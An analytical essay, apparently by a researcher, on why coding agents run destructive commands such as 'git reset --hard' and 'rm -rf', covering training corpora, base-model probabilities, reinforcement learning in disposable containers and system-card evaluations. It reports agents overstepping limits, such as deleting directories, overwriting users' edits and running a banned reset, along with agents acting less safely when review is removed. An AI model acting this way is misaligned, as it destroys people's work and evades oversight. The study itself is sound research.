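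Splitting a long thread for training can separate a command from its warning even if no text is removed. Zhu and colleagues joined documents from the same source end to end and cut the result into pieces of 2,048 tokens, later 4,096. The model trains on one piece at a time, so in a thread with dozens of answers, such as the one about forcing `git pull`, a warning at the top can't affect the prediction of a command in a later piece. A comment directly below its answer is more likely to be in the same piece, but the command comes first, so the model learns to predict the warning from the command rather than to withhold the command because of the warning.

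### Duplicates and quality filters

Popular advice exists in many copies, some with a warning that others lack. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 consecutive tokens. Counting words as tokens for simplicity, a 600-word tutorial has 581 such runs. If someone republishes it with a 15-word warning inserted in the middle, the new page has 596 runs, and 562 of them also occur in the original:

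562 / 596 ≈ 94%

The software would treat the improved page as a duplicate. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of the runs of text it has already processed, so it keeps whichever version it processes first, whether or not that version has the warning. Lozhkov and colleagues, by contrast, did not deduplicate their Stack Overflow data, so it still contains copies of the same idiom.

Their quality filter tests whether an answer matches its question. After finding many answers attached to the wrong questions, they asked a Llama 2 model to rate 20,000 question-answer pairs. They used the 10,000 best as positive examples and made negative examples by pairing the other answers with random questions. They then trained a small classifier on these examples and used it to score the rest of the data. The classifier should catch an answer about Java under a question about Git, but it has no obvious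 way to favour a careful answer about Git over a reckless one, since both match the question.

Some web filters may work against recovery advice. For their Common Crawl pages, Kandpal and colleagues used rules derived from C4, an earlier web corpus, that remove pages containing curly braces. Braces usually indicate program code, but Git also uses them in the names of reflog entries, such as `HEAD@{1}`, and of stashes, such as `stash@{0}`. The filter can therefore remove a tutorial that explains how to undo a hard reset and keep one that shows only the reset. It can also remove pages that show `rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`, which uses braces to make the shell stop if the variable is empty. Nobody seems to have measured how many such pages the rule removes. It did not apply to the Stack Exchange portion.

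Project files go through separate filters. When Kandpal and colleagues trained the Comma models on the Common Pile, they kept code in 15 languages, including shell, SQL and Markdown (the usual format for READMEs), but not Makefiles or Dockerfiles. The data for the largest StarCoder 2 model included about 10 million shell scripts, 2.8 million Makefiles and 1.9 million Dockerfiles. A `clean` task that runs `rm -rf build` would therefore be common in StarCoder 2's training text but rare in Comma's, except in READMEs and forum posts that quote it. Zhu and colleagues removed files in which more than a tenth of the lines contain "config" or "test", which must exclude many scripts that drop and rebuild a test database.

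GitHub discussions could replace some of the missing forum comments, because people often report there that a script has deleted their files. Lozhkov and colleagues kept comments on issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to a project). They removed pull-request comments of fewer than 20 characters unless they were part of a code review, so an ordinary comment such as "Careful, data loss!" would be removed. Kandpal and colleagues also kept these discussions, but their source doesn't record edits. If someone posts a destructive command and edits the post an hour later to add a warning, the corpus has only the original.

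### Counting an idiom and its warnings

Anyone can use Infini-gram, a search engine that counts exact strings, to measure how often a command appears in some of these corpora, including RedPajama, Dolma and the Pile. Such engines sort every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. All occurrences of `git reset --hard` therefore form one continuous block, and the engine counts them by finding the block's two ends. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed version of this method that makes 46 terabytes of text searchable with an index less than half the size of the text.

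For the question of warnings, a useful measure is the warned share. For a command c and a distance d, it is

W(c, d) = (occurrences of c with a warning within distance d) / (all occurrences of c)

The quick way to estimate it is to run two queries, following infini-gram's *API Endpoint*:

```
git reset --hard
git reset --hard AND warning OR careful OR lose OR backup
```

In this query language, OR takes precedence over AND, so the second query looks for the command near any one of the four words. The default maximum distance is 100 tokens, and a user can set it from 1 to 1,000. Dividing the second count by the first gives a rough estimate of the share of the command's occurrences that come with a warning, though it can be badly wrong. The engine counts co-occurrences, so a command near two of the words may count more than once. When a search term has over 50,000 matches, the engine estimates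 the combined count from a random sample of documents, which can produce a count of zero for common words, according to the documentation. A user can raise the limit to 500,000. According to infini-gram's *Python Package*, the version that runs on a researcher's own machine has no fixed limit.

Reading a sample by hand is slower but more reliable. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* accepts only a single, case-sensitive string, but it can return up to 10,000 characters on either side of a match. A researcher could set d to 500 characters, draw 400 occurrences at random and record whether each has a real warning within that distance. If 100 of them did (an invented result), the estimated share would be 25%, with a 95% margin of error of

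1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 4 percentage points

The sample has to be drawn at random from all the matches. The index sorts matches by the text that follows them, so neighbouring entries are often copies of the same page, and the first 400 could contain only a few dozen distinct texts.

No one appears to have published the share of appearances that come with a warning for any of the commands discussed here. Xu and colleagues used their index for a different problem, finding test questions that had leaked into web text. A count of this kind also would not explain why an agent ran a particular command. OLMoTrace, which matches a model's output to its training text, comes closer to that.

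Even a careful count would miss a lot. Searching for `rm -rf build` doesn't find `rm -fr build` or "just wipe the build folder". Searching for "warning" misses "I learned this the hard way" and returns complaints about compiler warnings. Developers also joke that `rm -rf /` will speed up a slow computer, and a program that counts strings can't distinguish the joke from advice. Duplicates inflate the totals, and the number of copies in a corpus isn't the number of times a model trains on the text. Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources up to six times in a run of one trillion tokens, and up to 16 times in a run of two trillion.

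The biggest omission is the state of the machine. Many targets of `rm -rf` are disposable, so if only a small share of all its examples carried a warning, that wouldn't show that developers are reckless. Comparing this share across targets, such as `node_modules` and a home directory, would be more informative. A researcher could also calculate it twice for the same Common Pile threads, with and without their comments. The difference would show how much of the warning text a pipeline loses when it takes only the posts.

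### Text by and about agents

In newer corpora, much of the programming text comes from models rather than people. Qin and colleagues assembled 171 billion tokens of synthetic code, compared with 20 billion from Stack Exchange. A language model produced the synthetic data by reading short pieces of code, writing questions about them and answering those questions. Automatic checks removed some bad examples, for instance by testing whether Python code had valid syntax. A syntax check accepts `shutil.rmtree(path)`, Python's equivalent of a recursive deletion, whatever the path contains. Synthetic answers also lack the complaints that users later post under forum answers.

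Kandpal and colleagues avoided datasets of model-generated text when building the Common Pile, mainly because the datasets' licensing status was unclear. The corpus is therefore a better guide to human advice, though people had been pasting ChatGPT's answers into forums before the team collected its data in late 2024.

Model developers could deliberately add agent transcripts, which record the commands an agent ran and their output, to a pretraining corpus. Qin and colleagues did something similar with question-and-answer sets originally made for later training stages. Text from agents could also enter by accident, because users paste agents' logs into bug reports and agents write descriptions of their own code changes. Lozhkov and colleagues removed bots partly by looking for keywords in usernames, but on today's data that filter would normally miss text that an agent posted from a developer's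 account. It is unknown how much of this text current corpora contain.

Models would learn different things from transcripts and forum threads. `rm -rf` prints nothing when it succeeds, so a typical transcript would show the command, an empty result and then the next step towards a finished task. If the session ran in a training container, nobody lost anything, and nothing in the text shows that the same command could do serious damage elsewhere. If developers keep only the successful sessions, they also exclude those in which the deletion ruined the task.

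Reports of accidents also add to the training corpus. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, describes agents using `rm -rf` to clear whole areas, or purging untracked files, to guarantee a clean start. The paper presents this behaviour as harmful, but also as what agents do. Experiments would be needed to determine whether training a model on such text makes the behaviour less or more likely.

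A base model from 2026 that tends to delete files before a fresh start may have learned this from developers' advice, or from text left by earlier agents that acquired the habit during RL. Comparing corpora from different years would help a little to distinguish the two. The Pile dates from 2020, before coding agents existed, and infini-gram mini also covers monthly web crawls from January to July 2025. An idiom already common in the Pile can't have started with agents. One that appears only in the newer crawls may have come from agents, but it may also have come from new tools and the people who write about them.

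## What a base model learns from the advice

A base model trained on any of these texts learns how probable each command is, given the text before it. That text often omits what made the command safe, such as whether anyone needed the files. An agent that acts on these probabilities runs the command itself, whereas a forum answer leaves that to the reader.

### From many pages to one probability

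Suppose that 1,000 passages in a corpus show Git refusing to overwrite local files. The next command is a hard reset in 600 of them, `git stash` in 300 and `git status` in 100. (These numbers are invented.) If the contexts were otherwise identical, the commands would contribute this much to the sum that pretraining reduces:

−(600 log p₁ + 300 log p₂ + 100 log p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities the model gives to the three commands. The sum is smallest when these probabilities match the commands' frequencies, which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gave the hard reset a probability of 0.9 would do better on 600 passages but much worse on the other 400.

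The model builds up the command one token at a time, so its probability is a product:

P(git reset --hard | x) = P(git | x) × P(reset | x, git) × P(--hard | x, git reset)

where x is the context. If most resets on such pages are hard ones, `--hard` becomes probable as soon as the model has written `git reset`, even if a milder reset would have done the job.

Real contexts rarely repeat word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. It learns to use whatever features of the text help to predict the command, such as the error message. It can use the value of the local changes only if something in the text indicates it.

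How often the hard reset comes up also depends on how the software picks a command from these probabilities. If it samples at random, the hard reset comes up 60% of the time. If it always takes the most probable token, the hard reset comes up every time, even though only a majority of developers use it.

### The missing condition

In another invented set of 100 terminal sessions, Git refuses a pull. In 80 of them the local changes are disposable, and the developer runs a hard reset. In the other 20 the changes are valuable, and the developer stashes them, so nobody loses valuable work. The developers made the changes themselves and didn't need to look at them first, so the sessions record only the refusal and the command.

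A model trained to predict these sessions as well as the text allows gives the hard reset a probability of 0.8 after any refusal. If it then acts in the 20 sessions with valuable changes, it will discard those changes in 16 of them on average, although the developers never did.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the general problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model trains on records of the expert's choices and their results, which omit what the expert knew. It therefore chooses at random but predicts a prize every time, because every choice in the records led to one. In effect, it treats its own choice as evidence about what is in the box.

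The same could happen after a hard reset. In the 100 sessions, every hard reset discarded something disposable, so the model would continue its own session as if nothing valuable had been lost. If that carries over to agents, an agent that has just destroyed someone's work would be unlikely to check for damage or tell the user about it.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a larger model or more text of the same kind would not help, because the information is missing from all of that text. They prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes the error, and they demonstrate this with small models in simple games. For destructive commands, the results would have to include the loss, so the retraining would need an environment that contains something valuable.

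The argument is weaker where the text does reveal the condition, for example through a directory name such as `build` or a question from someone who wants to discard their changes. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the observations are detailed enough to identify the situation. A coding agent can often get such observations easily by running `git status` or listing a directory before it deletes anything. But the developers in the example skipped that step because they already knew what it would show, and a model trained on their sessions would learn to skip it too.

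### From adviser to actor

Someone who suggests a command on a forum leaves the reader to decide whether to run it, and the reader can look through the directory, notice a file they want to keep and change their mind. An agent both proposes the command and runs it, unless its harness requires the user's approval first.

An agent's cases may also differ from those on the forum. Suppose that the state at risk is disposable in 95% of forum cases but in only 60% of an agent's cases. Both figures are invented. If people and agents run the same command regardless of what is at risk, 1,000 uses turn out like this:

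| | Forum cases | Agent's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on disposable state | 950 | 600 |
| Uses on valuable state | 50 | 400 |
| Share of uses that destroy something valuable | 5% | 40% |

The habit is identical in both columns, but it does eight times as much damage in the second. The forum column also assumes that readers never check. If they caught four in five of the 50 bad suggestions, only 10 of the 1,000 would destroy anything valuable, and the agent would do 40 times as much damage as the forum advice.

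To get its share down to 5%, the agent would have to treat the two kinds of state differently. Let r be the rate at which it runs the command on valuable state, as a fraction of its rate on disposable state. Then

0.4r / (0.6 + 0.4r) = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 0.08

The agent would have to run the command about a thirteenth as often when the context shows that the command could destroy something valuable. This reduction is called state sensitivity. Researchers can measure it with pairs of contexts that differ only in whether something valuable is at risk.

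*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how models act when nobody reviews their actions. It tested 20 fully trained models on records of agents using tools, cutting each record off at a risky point and asking the model for its next action. Some versions removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, for instance by executing it automatically instead of asking for confirmation. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original scenario, 45 became unsafe with this change. Increasing the number of people or things affected had a smaller effect, making 14 of 78 safe cases unsafe.

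Some of the 45 may be cases where the model did the same thing both times, since an action that is safe with a reviewer can be unsafe without one, just as a command from a forum can be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. In one example, though, the models did change their behaviour. They at first held back from sharing customers' personal data with an outside party, but shared it once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. The exact share is uncertain because other models judged the actions, and in a validation sample such judges agreed with people on 66 of 84 cases.

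### Flawed code that models repeat

No published study appears to have measured how often base models propose destructive commands. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examines shell commands written by language models, but it counts the software packages they invent and mentions destructive file operations only as a possible risk of compressing a model. The best available evidence therefore concerns other flaws that models may have picked up from developers.

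In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) trace the history of one of these flaws, which occurs in a short program for serving files from a public directory over the web. The program doesn't check the path in a visitor's request, so a request containing `../` can retrieve private files outside that directory. The earliest copy they found was posted in 2010 on GitHub's site for sharing snippets. Commenters there pointed out the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others insisted that the code was safe, probably because they had tested it with a browser or the download tool curl, which by default remove the `../` before sending the request. The code reached Stack Overflow in 2015, and the researchers found 1,756 projects on GitHub that they could exploit.

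The researchers then asked popular chatbots to write such a server, and 76 of 80 attempts had the flaw. When they asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 still had it. They couldn't tell whether the models had learned the pattern from forums and tutorials or from the projects that copied it. A model might also omit the check without having seen this program, because the shortest working solution omits it.

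Like many destructive commands, the code worked whenever its users tried it, and it spread despite the warnings. But it is flawed on any public server, whereas `rm -rf build` is usually the right command. The result shows that models can reproduce a popular pattern despite published warnings, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell when a command is appropriate.

Outdated functions are a better parallel, because whether a call is right depends on the library version. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave seven models the opening lines of 28,125 Python functions. The next line in each original used either an outdated library function or its replacement. Five of the models were code-completion models rather than assistants, which makes them fairly close to base models. Among completions that used either library function, the models chose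 the outdated one 70–90% of the time in old code and 9–18% of the time in current code.

The models evidently picked up a lot from the surrounding code. They did worse with PyTorch, a machine-learning library that had moved functions such as `torch.lstsq` without changing how programmers use them. The overall rate of outdated calls was roughly 50–70% for PyTorch, compared with under 20% for NumPy, where old and new code looked less alike. The pattern across the eight libraries is loose, but it fits the missing-condition argument, since Git gives the same refusal message whether the local changes are a stray debugging line or a week's work.

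These models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models succeeded only 48–51% of the time at writing code for a specified library version.

Wang and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the open models gave to the old and new functions. A researcher could measure the habit directly in a base model by giving it the record of a terminal session and comparing the probabilities of `git reset --hard` and `git stash` as the next command. The OLMo models would be good candidates because *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) made their 4.6 trillion tokens of training text searchable.

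Studies of ordinary bugs show that a correction somewhere in the corpus may not stop a model from repeating the mistake. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 known bugs from Java projects, gave seven models the code before each faulty line, and asked them to continue it. On average, a model produced about as many buggy lines (149) as correct ones (151), and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original mistake. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI's first Codex model was up to twice as likely to reproduce a known bug as the known correct code.

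Memorization isn't the only explanation, because code that misled a programmer can mislead a model in the same way. The lines are also a hard sample, since someone had already got each of them wrong. The results therefore apply only modestly to shell commands. Still, a warning added to an answer years later is like a bug fix, and it may do little if the training text also includes the version without the warning.

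Models don't simply reproduce the average forum answer. Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared 411 samples from nine models with 117 Stack Overflow answers on 31 security-sensitive tasks. He scored each by the share of recommended safeguards it contained minus the share of known bad practices. The models averaged 0.40 and the forum answers 0.12, partly because many of the answers were old. But when the task was to run a shell command with a user's input, the models used a dangerous method in 42% of samples, compared with 14% of the answers. That difference could be chance, since there were only 12 samples and seven answers for this task. Rashidi argues that models do well when a familiar library function provides the protection and badly when they have to anticipate a danger that the prompt doesn't mention. Prompts often don't mention uncommitted work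 that a command could destroy.

Flawed code in a model's prompt seems to affect the code it writes less than one might expect. *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) describes an experiment with 200 functions that had known flaws. Six models reproduced the flaws about as often after seeing the repaired version as after seeing the flawed one. This result shows what models copy from a prompt, which may differ from what they learn in training.

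Explicit instructions have a much stronger effect, even on base models. In *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), four base models wrote vulnerable code in 3.6–4.7% of ordinary tasks and in 77–92% of tasks whose context asked for something insecure. The two sets of tasks differed in other ways too, so the instruction may not account for the whole gap. Vaguer wording can also have an effect. "Make sure the working tree is clean" sets no limit on what an agent may remove, and *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* lists it among the phrases that led fully trained agents to delete whole directories.

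### Knowing the danger and declining to run the command

The corpora from which a base model learns these commands also contain manuals, warnings and accounts from people who deleted their home directories. Jallow and Bugiel found that the share of comments about security on Stack Overflow has risen steadily. A base model has plenty of text from which to learn that `rm -rf` is dangerous, and it would be surprising if a large one had not learned it.

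A base model can learn that `rm -rf` is dangerous and still predict it. On pages where someone asks whether `rm -rf /*` is dangerous, the answer is usually yes, while logs of failed builds often continue with `rm -rf build`. Pretraining makes both continuations more probable. They don't contradict each other, since most of the developers who typed the command also knew the risk. To decline, the model would have to predict something else at that point in the log, such as a backup or a question to the user. Developers do sometimes make backups, but the log doesn't show when they only stop to think.

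Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it in nine fully trained models, using 328 cases from simulated tool use. They first described each case in general terms, for example as an agent that frees up space on a nearly full disk by deleting files without checking whether they matter. The models identified these descriptions as risky more than 98% of the time. They recognised the risk in 60–88% of cases when shown the full record of the agent's actions, but acted safely in only 5–26% when put in the agent's place just before the risky step.

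The design exaggerates the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The cases also came from sessions in which an agent had already done something risky, and only the highest safety rating counted as a pass. The last figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work.

Other studies found a similar gap by different methods. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models reviewed vulnerable programs they had written and spotted the problem in 70 of 89. Asking for secure code at the outset had improved the results by only 4 percentage points on average. The paper attributes one persistent flaw, a missing check when C programs reserve memory, to how rarely C code online includes it. Shang and colleagues found that models generally acted more safely when they identified the risk in their reasoning,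 but a small Llama model still acted unsafely about half the time after stating the consequences. *OctoBench* (2026) describes a model that acknowledged a ban on destructive Git commands and then ran `git reset --hard` because the user wanted it.

A model can apply some of this knowledge when reminded. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, the share of safe actions rose from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 5% to 17% for Llama 3.1 70B. The warnings in the training text may therefore be useful even if they don't change a model's default behavior, because later training or a well-written prompt can get the model to apply them.

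All these tests of knowledge and action used models already trained to follow instructions. A base model has no settled policy of declining anything, and tends to match the level of care in the session it is continuing. An informative test of a base model would measure how far the probability of `git reset --hard` falls when the session has just displayed a long list of uncommitted edits.

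## How reinforcement learning in disposable containers changes the habit

If RL scores a rollout only on the project's tests, deleting a file lowers the score only if the tests need that file. A destructive command should therefore become more common if it helps the model pass and less common if it makes passing less likely. If it makes no difference, its rate should stay roughly the same as it was after earlier training.

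### The arithmetic of one command

One widely used training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times. Each rollout earns a reward R, which here is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the average for its group of G rollouts:

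Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A command gets the same credit as the rest of its rollout, whether or not it contributed to the result. (GRPO in its original form also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.)

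Let p be the share of rollouts that use a particular command, r₁ the success rate with it and r₀ the success rate without it. The average reward is p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀, so the mean advantage of the rollouts that contain the command is

r₁ − [p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀] = (1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Suppose the model runs `git reset --hard` in 40% of its rollouts and passes the tests 60% of the time when it does, compared with 50% when it doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) The mean advantage is then

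(1 − 0.4)(0.6 − 0.5) = 0.06

In 100 rollouts, that looks like this:

| | With the reset | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40 | 60 |
| Passed | 24 | 30 |
| Failed | 16 | 30 |
| Mean advantage | +0.06 | −0.04 |

Since 54 of the 100 rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of 0.46 and each failure has an advantage of −0.54. Among the rollouts that used the reset, the 16 failures push its probability down, and the 24 passes push it up by slightly more. The net effect is small, but training repeats it over many updates. The effect fades as p approaches 1, because few rollouts without the command remain for comparison. The formula also assumes a large group. In a small group of G rollouts, each rollout affects the average it is compared with, which multiplies the expected advantage by (G − 1)/G. With eight rollouts, 0.06 becomes 0.0525.

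The calculation has no term for what the reset destroyed. If 10 of the 24 successful rollouts had also discarded a file that the tests never open, those 10 would have the same advantage as the other 14.

A reset can help the agent pass the tests by clearing away its own failed edits, and deleting a build directory can remove stale files that make the tests fail. Both can also help when developers limit the number of steps in a rollout, because wiping a directory takes fewer steps than inspecting every file in it. Checking first uses up a step and rarely affects the result, since in most containers `git status` lists only changes that the agent made itself. RL could therefore make an agent check less often even if it leaves the number of resets unchanged.

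By the same arithmetic, RL can also weaken a popular idiom. If a training container has no network access, `rm -rf node_modules && npm install` deletes the packages and then fails to download them again. With r₁ = 0.1, r₀ = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the mean advantage is −0.24, and RL would suppress a command that forums recommend for good reason. RL could therefore strengthen one destructive idiom and weaken another, even if the model had learned both from the same pages.

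### Commands that follow a mistake

Developers could estimate r₁ − r₀ from their own training records, but the raw comparison can be misleading because agents tend to reset a project after something has gone wrong.

Suppose the model breaks the project partway through 50 of 100 rollouts. It resets in 40 of those, and 20 of them pass. It carries on without a reset in the other 10, and two of them pass. In the 50 rollouts without a mistake it never resets, and 40 pass. The success rate is 50% with the reset (20 of 40) and 70% without it (42 of 60). The formula gives the reset rollouts a mean advantage of −0.12, so the reset looks harmful. But after a mistake, resetting raises the chance of success from 20% to 50%.

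Training would on average make the reset more likely after a mistake. The average reward is 0.62, so the mean advantage is −0.12 for the rollouts that reset and −0.42 for those that carried on. Both are negative, but the model has to do something after a mistake, so the effect of training depends on the gap between the two. A fair estimate of the reset's effect would compare rollouts that had reached the same point. Researchers could copy a container just before the command and continue from the copies many times, with and without the reset.

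In this example, the model could learn the specific habit of discarding a project's current state when it looks broken. In the container, the model has usually caused the problem itself, but on a developer's computer, a project that looks broken may contain the developer's half-finished work.

### A habit that nobody punishes

If the command makes no difference to the score, r₁ equals r₀ and the mean advantage is zero, however common the command is. RL then has no systematic effect on how often the model uses it. A model that began RL with a reset rate of 30% would, on average, still have a rate of about 30% at the end. The habit comes from earlier training, and RL has neither rewarded nor removed it.

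A developer who finds that a destructive command raises the test score can change the tasks or the scoring so that it no longer does. That won't help if the command has no effect on the score and the model uses it out of habit. The developer would then have to give the model a reason to avoid the command, or change the text from which the model learned it.

The rate at which a model uses the reset can drift by chance, even if training pushes it neither up nor down on average. If three rollouts in a group of eight use the reset and all three happen to pass, its probability rises. Such chance updates cancel out on average, but in any one training run they can add up to a noticeable rise or fall. A small increase after a single run is therefore weak evidence that training rewarded the habit, and repeating the run with different random seeds would help distinguish reward from chance. Some training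 methods also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, which tends to keep an unpunished habit near its rate before reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning makes a destructive command more or less likely only through tasks that the model sometimes solves. If a task is so easy that every rollout in a group passes, or so hard that every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

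The effect can also differ between kinds of task. If a reset raises the success rate by 0.1 in half of the tasks and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the average difference is zero, but a model that can tell the halves apart can learn to reset only where it helps. A model could learn state sensitivity this way if some containers held work it should preserve and the score depended on preserving it, but ordinary containers don't provide that contrast.

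Training in disposable containers doesn't determine what a model will do when the state is valuable. Suppose RL raises how often the model runs a reset from 30% to 60% in containers where nothing matters. In a repository with someone's uncommitted work, the rate might also rise to 60%, or it might stay at 30%. The reward favours neither outcome, so the result depends on how similarly the model represents the two situations.

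An agent might also mistake a person's computer for a training container, and delete their files even though it knows that deleting a person's files is harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions, as one possible explanation of careless behaviour, that models may wrongly believe "they are only in a toy environment". OpenAI raises this as a reason to study what models write about being tested, and doesn't connect it with any particular deletion.

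### What OpenAI saw when users edited files

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that user edits made its Codex models more prone to destructive actions. This is the most direct public evidence that the contents of a training container matter. The card doesn't report how large the effect was, which commands the models used, or whether the base model behaved the same way.

Developers' advice and reinforcement learning in containers without other users could each explain the habit. In such a container, a change that the model doesn't recognise is probably left over from one of its own earlier steps, so reverting it does little harm and sometimes helps.

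OpenAI's remedy was to reward the model during RL for not reverting a simulated user's edits. The effect of such a reward depends on whether the model can see when it applies. Suppose that reverting unfamiliar edits raises the chance of passing the tests by 0.1, and that the developers add a bonus b for leaving a user's edits in place. (OpenAI publishes neither figure.) If every rollout includes a user's edits, any bonus above 0.1 makes it better to leave them alone. If only 5% of rollouts include them and the model can't tell which, the average benefit of leaving edits alone is 0.05b, and the bonus has to exceed

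0.1 / 0.05 = 2

which is twice the reward for solving the task. If the model can tell, for instance because a file has changed since it last read it, a bonus just above 0.1 is enough again. Training can then reduce reversions in those rollouts and leave the model free to discard its own failed edits in the rest. A simulated user therefore supplies the contrast that an ordinary container lacks, provided the edits leave some trace that the model can learn to recognise.

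To check whether the training worked, OpenAI built a test of how well a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published a month later, describes the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex and reports that model's score on the test.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Simulated user in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | Not mentioned |
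| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | Not mentioned |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | Yes |

The rise in scores is weak evidence that training with the simulated user helped. Avoidance had already risen by 0.04 between the first two models, whose cards don't mention this training. It rose by another 0.05 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model trained this way, but that model was also built on an updated reasoning model and trained to keep working on one task across several context windows (the limited stretches of text a model can process at once). Comparing it with a version trained identically but without the simulated user would have isolated the effect, but OpenAI reports no such version.

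The cards also give no margin of error. If the score is the share of test cases in which the model preserved everything, a score of 0.75 from 100 cases would have a 95% margin of more than 8 percentage points, larger than any single step in the table. With 1,000 cases, the margin would be just under 3 points. On this reading of the score, the models trained with the simulated user still failed in about a quarter of cases. That rate is less alarming if the cases were chosen to be difficult, and it is not an estimate of how often the models destroyed work in everyday use.

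Even a perfect score would not show where the habit came from, because the advantage acts on the model's current probabilities regardless of their origin. Success would show that the earlier reward had not been enough to prevent the behaviour, which would be true whether that reward had reinforced the habit or only failed to punish it.

### Changes in prompting and in the test

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex instructions in addition to this training, which makes later scores harder to compare. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tested and released the models in earlier cards with extra prompting meant to stop them overwriting data. It trained the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol (the largest), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest), to avoid overwriting data even without "extra cautious prompting", while also making them more autonomous.

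In this card's test, a model must complete a challenging task in an environment where testers have placed a user's changes and data. One score measures only whether the model avoided overwriting them, and the other also requires a correct solution.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and solved the task | Solved, as a share of the cases where it avoided overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
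| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

The last column is the combined score divided by the avoidance score, assuming both are shares of the same cases. Sol overwrote data slightly more often than GPT-5.5 but solved a slightly larger share of the tasks in which it left the data alone, so the two models tie on the combined score. A model can score well on avoidance without solving any tasks, since an agent that stops at the first conflict overwrites no one's work. GPT-5.5 preserved the data without solving the task in 44% of cases.

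The drop from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for Sol doesn't show that Sol's training made it more destructive. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which prompt it used for GPT-5.5 in this comparison. If it used the cautious prompt for GPT-5.5 but not for Sol, the prompt could account for the entire drop, and Sol might even be the more careful of the two if both ran without it. The earlier scores of 0.66 to 0.76 aren't directly comparable with these either, because the prompting changed in between and the description of the test no longer matches. In separate tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still at a low rate.

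Sol overwrote data in 17% of cases and solved 53% of the others, so in the notation above, p = 0.17 and r₀ = 0.53. The card doesn't report r₁, the share of the overwriting attempts that otherwise solved the task. RL with a reward based only on solving the task would have favoured overwriting in this environment if r₁ was above 53% and discouraged it if r₁ was below. If RL discouraged it, the remaining overwriting would need another explanation. OpenAI could calculate r₁ from results it already has, although the comparison with r₀ would have to allow for mistakes made before the overwriting.

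The GPT-6 Astra card reports a different measure of destructive behaviour. The GPT-5.6 card included the overwriting test in its chapter on model safety, but that chapter in the Astra card covers only harmful requests and images. Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI reports how often models caused unintended outcomes in simulated workplace applications such as email, project management and sales software. The testers gave the models ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but every task could be completed safely.

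| Rate of destructive actions | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| With the confirmation policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user for approval. For the GPT-5.6 models, adding it lowered the observed rate from 2–3% to zero without further training. A harness can evidently hide or expose a tendency that training produced, so comparing two models is informative only if both have the same instructions. These rates can't be converted into overwriting scores, because deleting the wrong record in a sales application is a different task from merging a user's edits into a file.

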